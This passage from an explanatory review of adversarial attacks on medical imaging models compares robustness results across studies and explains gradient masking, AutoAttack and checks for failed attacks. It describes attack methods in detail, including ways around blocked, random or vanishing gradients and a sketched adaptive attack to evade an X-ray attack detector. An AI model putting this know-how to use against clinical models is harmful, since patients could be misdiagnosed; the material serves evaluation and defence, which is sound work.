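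A convolutional network with more parameters and more pre-training data than the ResNet was about as vulnerable, so neither factor explains the transformer's advantage. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded on 3.11 percent of tiles for the transformer and 24.00 percent for the ResNet at a budget of 0.0015. The transformer's advantage is therefore unlikely to come only from gradients that make PGD less effective.

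But the transformer's advantage over the ResNet is smaller than the claimed "orders of magnitude". PGD succeeded on 14.44 percent of tiles for both models, at a perturbation size of 0.0015 for the transformer and 0.00025 for the ResNet. By this measure, the transformer tolerated changes six times as large, though even those were probably less than half a grey level.

At a much larger perturbation budget of 0.1, the difference between the two models nearly disappeared, with PGD succeeding on 64.00 percent of tiles for the ResNet and 60.89 percent for the transformer. Even these rates may be too low. AutoAttack is normally much stronger than FGSM, but it succeeded on fewer tiles for the ResNet (54.89 percent), which suggests a problem with the attack settings.

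Later experiments show that a transformer alone does not make a medical model robust. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) used PGD to lower the accuracy of some medical classifiers built on a vision transformer to below 1 percent. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) found that PGD defeated fine-tuned vision-language models that also process images with a transformer. Neither study compared transformers with convolutional networks, so transformers may still be the more robust of the two at the same attack budget.

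The pathology results suggest that training matters more than architecture. At the largest budget in the table, the adversarially trained ResNet had an AUROC of 0.932, compared with 0.827 for the ordinary transformer and 0.906 for the adversarially trained transformer.

### Small networks and large ones

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* tested whether oversized networks are easier to attack. It compared a simple five-layer convolutional network with ResNets of 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin images and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina. After ordinary training, all five had similar clean accuracy on each kind of image. The ResNets, but not the five-layer network, were then trained adversarially. The table gives accuracy under PGD, in percent, with budgets as published.

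| Images | Training | ε | Five-layer | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Ordinary | 1 | 88.37 | 15.07 | 7.10 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Skin | Ordinary | 0.1 | 92.63 | 53.30 | 38.17 | 41.83 | 43.63 |
| OCT | Ordinary | 2 | 78.35 | 55.85 | 35.23 | 37.98 | 36.13 |
| Chest X-ray | Adversarial | 10 | Not tested | 82.14 | 74.05 | 72.96 | 61.11 |
| Skin | Adversarial | 1 | Not tested | 82.37 | 74.49 | 80.01 | 74.92 |
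| OCT | Adversarial | 4 | Not tested | 47.28 | 62.56 | 57.06 | 67.95 |

The study recommends that developers who lack the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs well enough. The five-layer network's results support this advice, but they come from the attack budgets at which the gap between the most and least robust networks was widest, so the advantage would be smaller at other budgets.

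The effect may also have little to do with size. The five-layer network uses unusually wide filters, 7 by 7 pixels, and doubles their number at each layer. By this description, its filters contain about 8.5 million weights, so it is simple mainly because it has few layers. It also lacks a ResNet's shortcut connections, and either difference could affect robustness.

Among the ordinary ResNets, the 8-layer version was the most robust on all three kinds of image, but the other three followed no consistent order. On skin images, ResNet-50 did slightly better than ResNet-20. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15.77 points for ResNet-32 on skin images.

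After adversarial training, ResNet-8, the smallest network, was still the most robust on X-rays and skin images but the least robust on OCT scans, where ResNet-50 did best. ResNet-50 also had by far the highest clean accuracy on those scans, at 88.67 percent compared with 78.12 percent for ResNet-8.

The OCT scores probably overstate robustness. The attack aimed for the least likely of four diagnoses, which is harder than causing any wrong diagnosis.

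### What adversarial training buys and costs

In the kidney cancer task, adversarial training slightly lowered the ResNet's clean AUROC, from 0.960 to 0.954, and raised its AUROC under the strongest of the three main attacks from 0.429 to 0.932. In the stomach cancer task, clean AUROC fell further, from 0.782 to 0.754, and AUROC under attack rose from 0.000 to only 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 0.0015 for both training and the strongest test, so these results show protection against an attack the network was trained on.

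The transformer had less room to improve because it was already more robust before adversarial training. In the kidney task, the training lowered its clean AUROC by 0.020 and its AUROC under the weakest attack from 0.944 to 0.932. It helped only at the two larger attack budgets.

The model-complexity study found much larger losses in clean accuracy from adversarial training. On chest X-rays, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for ResNet-8 and 12.5 points for ResNet-32. The adversarially trained ResNet-32 misread about 15 of every 100 unaltered X-rays, compared with about 3 for the ordinary ResNet-32. On OCT scans, the reported losses ranged from 6.5 to 32.3 points, but these are less certain because the study lists identical clean accuracies for the four ordinary ResNets on OCT scans and skin images, which is probably a copying error.

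By contrast, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2021) reports no significant loss of AUROC when the training set is large and the network has dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal values using averages from the training images. The dual version keeps separate averages for clean and attacked images, so the attacked images do not distort the averages for clean ones. In the study, the models generalised well to 22,433 X-rays from another institution.

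Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried the same technique on their kidney cancer ResNet and saw no benefit over ordinary adversarial training. The AUROC on clean images was 0.946, compared with 0.954 with ordinary adversarial training.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of score. The two studies that found little loss of performance measured AUROC, which can stay the same while accuracy at a fixed threshold falls. The studies also set different limits on the size of the perturbations used in training. The complexity study trained its OCT networks with a limit of 10/255, about 26 times the limit in the pathology study if both used inputs from 0 to 1.

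Finlayson and colleagues ask how developers should weigh protection from attacks against a higher rate of ordinary misdiagnosis. The answer depends partly on how common attacks are. Suppose adversarial training lowers a network's clean accuracy from 90 to 87 percent and raises its accuracy under attack from 0 to 60 percent. The training would then reduce total errors only if attackers altered more than about 1 in 21 images. Even if attacks are rarer, the defence could be worthwhile if the errors they cause are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

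### Vision-language models

Pramana and colleagues used a benchmark of 88,995 image-question pairs covering eight types of medical imaging, including CT, MRI and ultrasound. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, one that answers directly and one that writes out its reasoning first. They then trained both versions adversarially.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
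|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 78.00% | 59.50% |
| Fine-tuned, direct answer | 95.43% | 26.07% |
| Fine-tuned, with reasoning | 94.25% | 25.14% |
| Adversarially trained, direct answer | 92.77% | 82.27% |
| Adversarially trained, with reasoning | 91.47% | 84.45% |

Fine-tuning made the model much more accurate on clean images but far more vulnerable to attack. PGD lowered accuracy by 18.5 points without fine-tuning and by about 69 points after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen the fine-tuned direct-answer model, which got about three-quarters of the questions wrong under attack.

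Accuracy fell to 25 or 26 percent, which is about what guessing would score if most questions had four possible answers. An attack that reliably steered the model to wrong answers could push accuracy well below that.

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than three points and raised accuracy under attack by more than 56 points. But Pramana and colleagues do not give the test attack's budget, so the size of the change the model withstood is unknown. They also describe the training attack inconsistently. In the main text it changes the image, but in the appendix it changes the model's input embeddings, the numerical form in which the model processes its inputs. They acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the text or attacks designed to disrupt the reasoning.

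The paper suggests that reasoning improves robustness, because the adversarially trained model with reasoning scored 2.2 points higher under attack than the one that answered directly. But the reasoning model also went through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which could explain the difference. Among the models with ordinary fine-tuning, the reasoning version did slightly worse under attack.

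### Models trained across hospitals

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without sharing patient images. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated weights to a central server, which combines them. Fime and colleagues simulated five hospitals and compared four versions of federated learning. They built their classifiers on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and kept its image-processing part fixed in the main experiments.

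Robustness varied widely between versions and types of image. On CT images of organs, a model trained by simply averaging the hospitals' updates scored 90.12 percent on clean images and 77.01 percent under the weakest PGD attack (ε = 0.01). A version in which each hospital kept its own normalisation layers fell from 72.93 to 2.77 percent. On images of kidney cells, the averaging model also fell, from 58.96 to 3.73 percent.

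These PGD scores probably overstate robustness, because the attack could not use its full budget. Its ten steps covered only 60 percent of ε at the weakest and strongest settings and 33 percent at the middle one. On the organ images, FGSM lowered the simple averaging model's accuracy more than PGD did at the two smaller budgets, to 66.34 percent at ε = 0.01.

Another result needs testing with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it. When Fime and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CLIP model, the version with local normalisation scored 89.33 percent on organ images under PGD at ε = 0.05. That model had no adversarial training, and Ma and colleagues' undefended networks failed under much smaller perturbations. FGSM was again slightly more damaging than PGD.

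A defence that alters each image before classification raised the simple averaging model's accuracy on kidney cells under the weakest PGD attack from 3.73 to 32.07 percent. But accuracy was exactly 32.07 percent under all four attacks at all three strengths, as it would be if the model gave the same answer for every image. On organ images, the same defence lowered accuracy under the weakest PGD attack from 77.01 to 20.97 percent.

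Fime and colleagues conclude that changes made at one hospital spread through the shared model. Their FGSM and PGD results do not show this, because altering an image at test time leaves the model's weights unchanged. Their separate data poisoning experiment, in which compromised hospitals corrupt the training, is more relevant.

### A model that checks CT image quality

Balli and colleagues attacked a cylinder-detecting network meant to help hospitals choose CT settings with a low radiation dose. FGSM changed the network's confidence rating in up to 75 percent of cases at intermediate perturbation sizes. Attacks on the predicted location succeeded less often, about 42 percent of the time at moderate perturbation sizes.

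The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error, succeeded against the confidence rating in 52 percent of cases. After adversarial training, its success rate fell to 7 percent, and the network performed its normal task as well as before. New adversarial examples were generated throughout this training because training on a fixed set had brought no improvement.

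The improvement is encouraging, but the attack may not have been strong enough to measure it properly. This form of the Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so a successful search should eventually find an error in almost any image. The attack succeeded in only about half of cases against the undefended network, which suggests that the search often missed errors that existed. Adversarial training may have made the search harder without removing most of the errors. Balli and colleagues did not check the result with PGD.

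They also compared 93 measures of image texture and brightness before and after the attacks. Most hardly changed, but successful FGSM attacks on the confidence rating increased one measure of local texture by about 35 percent. This suggests that the network relied partly on fine texture that people would not notice.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

All these studies found undefended models that made far more errors after small, deliberate changes to the image. Where researchers tried adversarial training, it usually reduced these errors, at least under attacks similar to those used in training. The sizes of these effects cannot be compared between studies.

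| Study | Undefended model | Result under attack | Published budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | Pneumothorax classifier | 0% accuracy | 0.02 |
| Ma and colleagues | Skin classifier | 0.43% accuracy | 1/255 |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | Kidney cancer ResNet | 0.429 AUROC | 0.0015 |
| Pramana and colleagues | Fine-tuned vision-language model, direct answer | 26.07% accuracy | Not stated |
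| Fime and colleagues | Organ classifier, simple averaging | 77.01% accuracy | 0.01, not fully used |
| Balli and colleagues | CT image-quality network | 52% attack success | No fixed limit |

The organ classifier has the highest accuracy in the table, but the attack on it could not use its full budget. The kidney cancer ResNet appears to have done better than the pneumothorax classifier, whose AUROC fell to 0, but PGD could probably change the ResNet's input pixels by only about 0.4 grey levels, compared with 2.55 for the other model. The ResNet's AUROC is also calculated per patient, not per image.

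Older results vary just as much. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* lists studies in which gradient attacks reduced accuracy by 30 to 100 percent. One of the smallest reductions came from an FGSM attack that badly distorted mammograms, lowering their structural similarity to below 0.2. The larger reductions came from other networks and kinds of image, so we cannot tell from this list whether mammography models are more robust.

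Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, as long as the same attack is used on every model with the same images and the attack works properly. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' comparison at small budgets largely meets these conditions, so it is good evidence that their transformer was more robust than their ResNet. To test whether a kidney cancer model is more robust than a pneumothorax model, researchers would also need a way to decide which changes to a microscope slide and an X-ray count as equally large.

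## When a model passes the test without being robust

A robustness score is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. PGD searches for adversarial examples by following the gradient of the loss. If that gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, and the model gets a high score. This is called gradient masking. An attacker who uses a different search method can still find the examples that PGD missed.

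Developers usually mask gradients by accident. They may add a component that blocks gradients or use a training method that masks them, as FGSM training can.

### Blocked, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can make the gradient unreliable, and a way to get around each.

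A model can pass the test without being robust if one of its processing steps blocks the gradient the attack needs. Suppose a defence reduces an X-ray from 256 grey levels to 32 before the network reads it, to try to erase small changes. This filter rounds the pixel values, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and no gradient reaches the pixels. The attacker can run the real filter on the forward pass but treat it as if it changed nothing on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but usually good enough over many steps because the filter changes the image so little. The approximation should be used only on the backward pass, because when Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

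A defence can also add random noise each time the network runs, so that gradients for the same image differ between runs. A tester can counter this by averaging many gradients before each step, a method called expectation over transformation. Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages +0.1 and varies between runs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient then has the correct sign only 54 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the average of 25 gradients and 84 percent for the average of 100.

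Third, a defence may pass the image through a long chain of calculations, for example by cleaning it repeatedly with another network. If each of 20 rounds shrinks the gradient tenfold, almost none of it reaches the pixels. The attacker can sometimes avoid the chain by searching only among images that the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Without added adversarial training, the six kept between 0 and 9 percent accuracy, and the seventh kept 55 percent. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, including the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

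### When the network is too confident

A network can also mask its own gradient by being very confident. Suppose a version of the pneumothorax network has a single output z, which is positive when it predicts pneumothorax. The probability is p = 1/(1 + e^−z), and for a patient who has a pneumothorax, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (p − 1)·∇z

The factor p − 1 shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

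| Output z | p in 32-bit arithmetic | p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.858 | −0.142 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 |

Neighbouring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At a logit of z = 18, the true probability is only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ below 1, so the computer rounds it to 1. This happens once z passes about 17. The gradient is then zero at every pixel, so PGD's steps don't change the image, however many it takes. A random start helps only if it lands where z is below about 17.

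Dividing the output by 10 before the attack solves the problem. An output of 18 becomes 1.8, which is still positive, so the prediction does not change. But p − 1 is now −0.142, and every pixel gets the sign that exact arithmetic would have given it at the original output of 18.

How easily the gradient rounds to zero depends on the software as well as the network. In a network with two separate logits, part of the gradient stays nonzero until the logits differ by roughly 90 to 100, because 32-bit numbers can be much closer together near 0 than near 1. Some programs also avoid the rounding by calculating 1 − p directly.

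Croce and Hein found that a CIFAR-10 network built by Atzmon and colleagues passed a PGD test without being robust. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss was zero for almost every input value. The network classified 81.30 percent of unaltered images correctly, and 79.67 percent under PGD with this loss. Stronger attacks lowered its accuracy to 40.22 percent. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD's estimate much more accurate. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17 percent accuracy under attack, so they had evidently not relied on the failed test.

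### Gradients that pull in opposite directions

Even a gradient that is neither blocked nor tiny can mislead an attack. Many attacks maximise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the logit of the true class. They can do this by raising the wrong logit or lowering the true one. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Imbalanced Gradients* that these two aims may require opposite changes to a pixel, and that following the larger gradient may lead away from the adversarial example.

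The table gives a made-up example with one pixel and a budget of 2.

| Change to the pixel | True-class logit | Wrong-class logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.5 | 4 | Wrong |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | Correct |
| +2 | 1 | 0 | Correct |

Suppose that, at the starting point, brightening the pixel lowers the true logit at a rate of 1 and the wrong logit at a rate of 0.5. The margin loss then rises at a rate of 0.5, so PGD brightens the pixel until it reaches +2, where the prediction is still correct. An attack that maximized only the wrong logit would have darkened the pixel and succeeded.

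Ma and colleagues therefore attack one logit at a time before returning to the full margin loss. They tested 17 defences based on adversarial training and found six that were affected, where their attack lowered accuracy by more than 2 percentage points compared with the best existing single attack. They name label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident, as a major cause. Methods for detecting blocked, random or vanishing gradients do not detect this problem.

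### AutoAttack

In 2020, Croce and Hein released AutoAttack to make weak tests less common. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. A tester chooses only the norm and the perturbation budget, so a poorly chosen step size cannot weaken the test.

The first attack is PGD with cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change then. With a budget of 8 grey levels, the first steps are 16 levels, large enough to cross the whole allowed range. After four halvings, each step is one grey level.

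The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − z_wrong) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

Here z_y is the logit of the true class, z_wrong is the highest logit of any other class, and z_1st and z_3rd are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. If the logits are 20, 2 and −10 and the first class is correct, the loss is −18/30, or −0.6. Dividing all three logits by 10 gives −1.8/3, which is also −0.6. Large logits alone therefore cannot weaken this attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss and runs the attack once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.

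The third attack, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class. It uses the gradients of the logits and often works when attacks that use the gradient of the loss fail. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that move the image toward misclassification, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

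Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks with defences that involve no randomness. For 48 of them, the attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, which its developers had tested using PGD with 180 restarts, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than reported.

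The next table shows the percentage accuracy of four of these networks under each attack. Each network is named after its defence's first author.

| Network | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taghanaki, MNIST | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
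| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the Taghanaki network's accuracy to zero, while PGD with cross-entropy left it at 30.50 percent. This difference is strong evidence of gradient masking. The Pang network kept almost all its accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy but had no robustness. Square Attack was the best single attack on the Xiao network, while FAB found no adversarial examples for it.

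None of the component attacks worked well on every network. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 percentage points higher than the best attack on the same network did, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted logit-ratio attack was the most reliable, always less than 12 points behind the best.

Defences with random components need a modified attack. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients before each step and left out the FAB attack, because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can reverse the result. Accuracy was below the reported figure in all nine tests of such defences, and more than 10 percentage points below it in seven.

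### The problem with two-class diagnosis

Many diagnostic networks answer yes or no, and the logit-ratio loss needs a third logit. Using the second logit in its place would not help. For a correctly classified image, the top and bottom of the fraction would be the same, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient zero. The targeted version needs four logits, because its denominator is

z_1st − (z_3rd + z_4th)/2

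The standard AutoAttack therefore does not fit the pneumothorax network, or even a network that distinguishes three types of kidney cancer. A test of either network leaves out the component that was most reliable in Croce and Hein's experiments.

For two classes, a tester can use the margin loss instead of cross-entropy. If m is the true logit minus the other one, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m) and the margin loss is −m. Both rise as m falls, so their gradients have the same sign at every pixel, and L-infinity PGD with a fixed step size takes the same steps with either. When the network is very confident, however, rounding can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero while leaving the margin gradient nonzero. Croce and Hein note that extreme scaling of the logits could in principle mask the margin gradient as well.

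The tester can run automatic PGD on the margin loss and add FAB and Square Attack, neither of which needs a third class. If the network has only one output, the tester can add a second logit fixed at 0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A report should describe these substitutions, because a reader who sees only the name "AutoAttack" will assume the standard attacks were used.

### Keeping the worst result for each image

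AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose the pneumothorax network reads 100 out of 100 X-rays correctly, but attack A fools it on images 1 to 40 and attack B fools it on images 31 to 60.

| Test | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 1 to 40 | 60% |
| Attack B alone | 31 to 60 | 70% |
| Average of the two scores | – | 65% |
| Worst result for each image | 1 to 60 | 40% |

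A model might classify 60 percent of X-rays correctly under one attack and 70 percent under the other, but only 40 percent correctly under both. An attacker can try both attacks on each X-ray and use whichever works, so 40 percent is the relevant score. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring image by image for this reason. Reporting the lower of the two separate scores would overstate robustness by 20 points, and reporting their average would overstate it by 25.

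The gain from combining attacks depends on how different they are. On the Xiao network, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 20.44 percent, and the combination reduced it to 18.50 percent. Adding the basic iterative method to PGD would usually gain little, because the two are nearly identical.

For AUROC, the tester can apply the same principle to the scores. The tester keeps the lowest disease score that any attack produced for each patient with the disease, and the highest for each healthy patient.

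### Checking whether an attack has failed

Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both list signs that an attack is not working properly. Most of these signs involve comparing the attack with one that should be weaker.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Run FGSM and PGD at the same budget | PGD fools the network more often |
| Run a gradient-free attack and compare image by image | It rarely succeeds where a gradient attack failed |
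| Attack through a similar substitute network | This succeeds less often than the white-box attack |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes per image | They find nothing that PGD missed |
| Increase the budget | Success keeps rising and eventually reaches 100% |
| Double the number of steps | Success does not rise |
| Attack the same network without its defence | The attack succeeds |

Testing with a very large perturbation budget is an easy check to apply to X-ray models. If pixel values range from 0 to 1 and ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image. Only a network that always gives the same answer could keep any accuracy, so a score well above zero nearly always means that the attack failed to find adversarial images that exist.

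A failed check is a sign of a problem, but it can have more than one cause. Where FGSM did more damage than PGD in Fime and colleagues' hospital simulation, the cause could be masked gradients or the short PGD steps.

Passing the checks does not prove that a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues call their own list neither necessary nor sufficient, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, provide a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. The defence's developers had reported that it passed all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at ε = 4/255.

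| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary PGD | PGD with 25 averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | Not needed |
| With noise | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise appeared to add almost 10 points of robustness, but once the attack averaged out the randomness, the network with noise did 6 points worse than the one without. The network with noise still kept 44.50 percent accuracy, probably because of the adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the checks, but warn that this may not catch every case.

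An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, rather than taken from a fixed list. Carlini and colleagues regard it as the most important part of any evaluation. The tester asks why existing attacks might fail on the defence, then changes the loss, the gradient or the search accordingly. The attack must cover the whole system, including any filter or detector. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for assuming that an attacker doesn't know about the defence. Such attacks take work, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release their code and trained models.

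### When AutoAttack seems weaker than PGD

A result from Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' kidney cancer study appears to fail these checks badly. At ε = 0.1, AutoAttack succeeded on fewer tiles than PGD, although AutoAttack includes an improved form of PGD. The table shows attack success rates for the three networks without adversarial training.

| Network | PGD, ε = 0.0015 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.0015 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Square Attack, ε = 0.1 | AutoAttack, ε = 0.1 |
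|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 50.22% | 48.67% | 64.00% | 54.89% | 54.89% |
| Larger convolutional network | 45.56% | 56.89% | 63.33% | 58.00% | 58.00% |
| Vision transformer | 14.44% | 13.33% | 60.89% | 55.78% | 55.78% |

The set-up may partly explain why AutoAttack did worse than ordinary PGD, but it doesn't fully explain it. The task has three classes, so AutoAttack's targeted logit-ratio attack could not run as published. However, AutoAttack would still have included PGD with cross-entropy, which should do about as well as ordinary PGD.

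The counting method is a more likely explanation. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the network's prediction. PGD can therefore succeed on a tile the network had already misread, for example by changing the prediction from one wrong cancer type to the other. Croce and Hein define adversarial examples only for images the network classified correctly. If the AutoAttack software skipped the misread tiles, its success rate could never exceed the network's accuracy on unaltered tiles.

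The results fit this explanation well. Square Attack and AutoAttack have identical success rates on all three networks at ε = 0.1, as they would if both had reached the same ceiling. On the larger convolutional network, increasing the budget 67-fold raised AutoAttack's success rate only from 56.89 to 58.00 percent. If these rates are ceilings, the networks classified between 55 and 58 percent of tiles correctly. This accuracy is low, but it is possible with a per-patient AUROC of about 0.96, because each patient's result averages 100 tiles.

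If this is right, AutoAttack completely defeated all three networks at ε = 0.1, so the transformer had no advantage there. The accuracy on unaltered tiles would settle the question, but the paper's main text does not give it.

### A network joined to a random forest

Three medical studies from 2026 show how hard it can be to tell robustness from a failed or misplaced test. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Chahid, Chahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that combines a convolutional network with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. The forest uses statistics such as the skewness of the pixel values and the randomness of the image's frequencies. The final score is 0.4 times the network's output plus 0.6 times the forest's.

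A decision tree gives the same output until a value crosses a threshold, so the forest provides no useful gradient. If the researchers had run ordinary PGD on the combined network and forest, a good score might have been due to gradient masking. They avoided this by using only the network's gradients, but they assumed that the attacker did not know about the forest. They did not test attackers who do know about it, leaving that to future work.

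The study reports an AUROC of 0.919 at ε = 0.006, compared with 0.700 for adversarial training, and presents this as better diagnostic robustness. But the published algorithm outputs only "clean" or "adversarial", so its AUROC measures how well it detects attacked X-rays, not how well it diagnoses disease. The comparison is also unfair because adversarial training teaches a network to diagnose correctly despite an attack, not to detect one.

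Adding the forest improved detection only slightly, raising the network's AUROC from 0.842 to 0.863 at ε = 0.003 and from 0.901 to 0.919 at ε = 0.006. The network's high AUROC without the forest suggests that the attack was not aimed at the detector, since white-box PGD would normally push an undefended detector's AUROC far below 0.5.

An adaptive attack looks feasible. If the attacker drives the network's output to 0, the forest must output at least 0.83 for the combined score to reach the alarm threshold of 0.5. The forest is not differentiable, but the statistics it uses are mostly smooth functions of the pixels. An attacker could add a penalty to the PGD loss that keeps those statistics close to their original values, or run Square Attack on the combined score. Until someone tries this, the result shows only that the system can often recognise attacks that were not designed to evade it.

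### Malaria networks with rounded weights

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers* tested networks that classify blood cells as infected or uninfected, for use in portable microscopes. To save memory, the researchers converted the weights of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. They had expected the rounding to disrupt an attacker's gradients.

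Rounding seemed to protect the network against FGSM. The 8-bit version kept 68 percent accuracy, while the 32-bit version fell to 15 percent. But 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03 reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to zero. The malaria study concludes that rounding gives no real protection and attributes the misleading FGSM score to gradient masking.

The conclusion holds because a score of zero is conclusive at the stated budget, but the explanation is doubtful. In the published procedure, both attacks compute their gradients on the 32-bit network, and the researchers then feed the attacked images to both the 32-bit and 8-bit versions. No gradient passes through the 8-bit network, so its rounding could not have masked the gradients.

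The tests of the 8-bit network were therefore transfer attacks, with the nearly identical 32-bit network as the substitute. FGSM may have left many images just past the 32-bit network's decision boundary, where slight differences between the versions were enough to restore the correct answer. PGD probably pushed the images further past it. Measuring how far each attacked image lies from the boundary would test this explanation.

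The 8-bit transformer still classified 81 percent of images correctly at ε = 0.1 under PGD attacks computed on MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network. The researchers describe this as a strong natural defence against transfer attacks. But attacks computed on the 32-bit version of the same transformer reduced the 8-bit version's accuracy to zero at a smaller budget. MobileNetV3 was a poor substitute for the transformer, and an attacker who obtained the original 32-bit weights would have a much better one.

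### An audit that trains and tests with FGSM

In the third study, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), AI agents carry out a written security audit of models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care from tables of numbers instead of images. The audit produces a score out of 100, with 35 points based on how much FGSM lowers the AUROC.

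The most heavily defended models use XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and are trained on data that includes FGSM examples. Because trees have no useful gradient, the audit fits a logistic regression to 30 percent of the training data and computes FGSM on that substitute. The attack did not lower the XGBoost model's AUROC on either dataset, so each model received the full 35 points.

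Eniolade gives two possible explanations and says the audit cannot distinguish between them. The training may have worked, or the changes computed with the logistic regression may never have been in a direction that harms XGBoost, making them little more than noise. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model only with the attack used in its training.

This uncertainty could change the audit's verdict. The defended breast cancer model scored 90.41, above the 80 points the audit requires to rate a model ready for production. If a better attack lowered the model's AUROC by more than 0.30, its score would drop below 80.

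Another part of the audit uses no gradients. It moves each case in a straight line towards the nearest example of the opposite class and counts the steps until the prediction changes. This test doesn't resolve the doubt, because an undefended logistic regression scored 0.974 out of 1 on it, although FGSM had almost completely destroyed the same model's AUROC. The test could have missed a weakness in XGBoost in the same way.

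The audit lacks a simple control, an XGBoost model without the special training. If the same attack also failed on that model, the substitute would be the likely reason. A gradient-free attack that searched in many directions on the defended model itself would be a stronger test.

Two of the three AI systems received a perfect mark on the audit in all 18 of their runs. The marking scheme compares their answers with reference values computed by the same method, so a perfect mark means the system carried out the audit as written, including its weak FGSM test.

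### Where AutoAttack stands now

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence. Researchers still use it that way for image classifiers. Huang and colleagues based their 2026 comparison of robust networks on it, as did Bunzel in the same year.

Ma and colleagues combined their attack on separate logits with other attacks, and the set beat AutoAttack on most of the defences they tried. Doldo and colleagues found that some images fool a model only after thousands of PGD steps, so AutoAttack's 100 steps per run can be too few.

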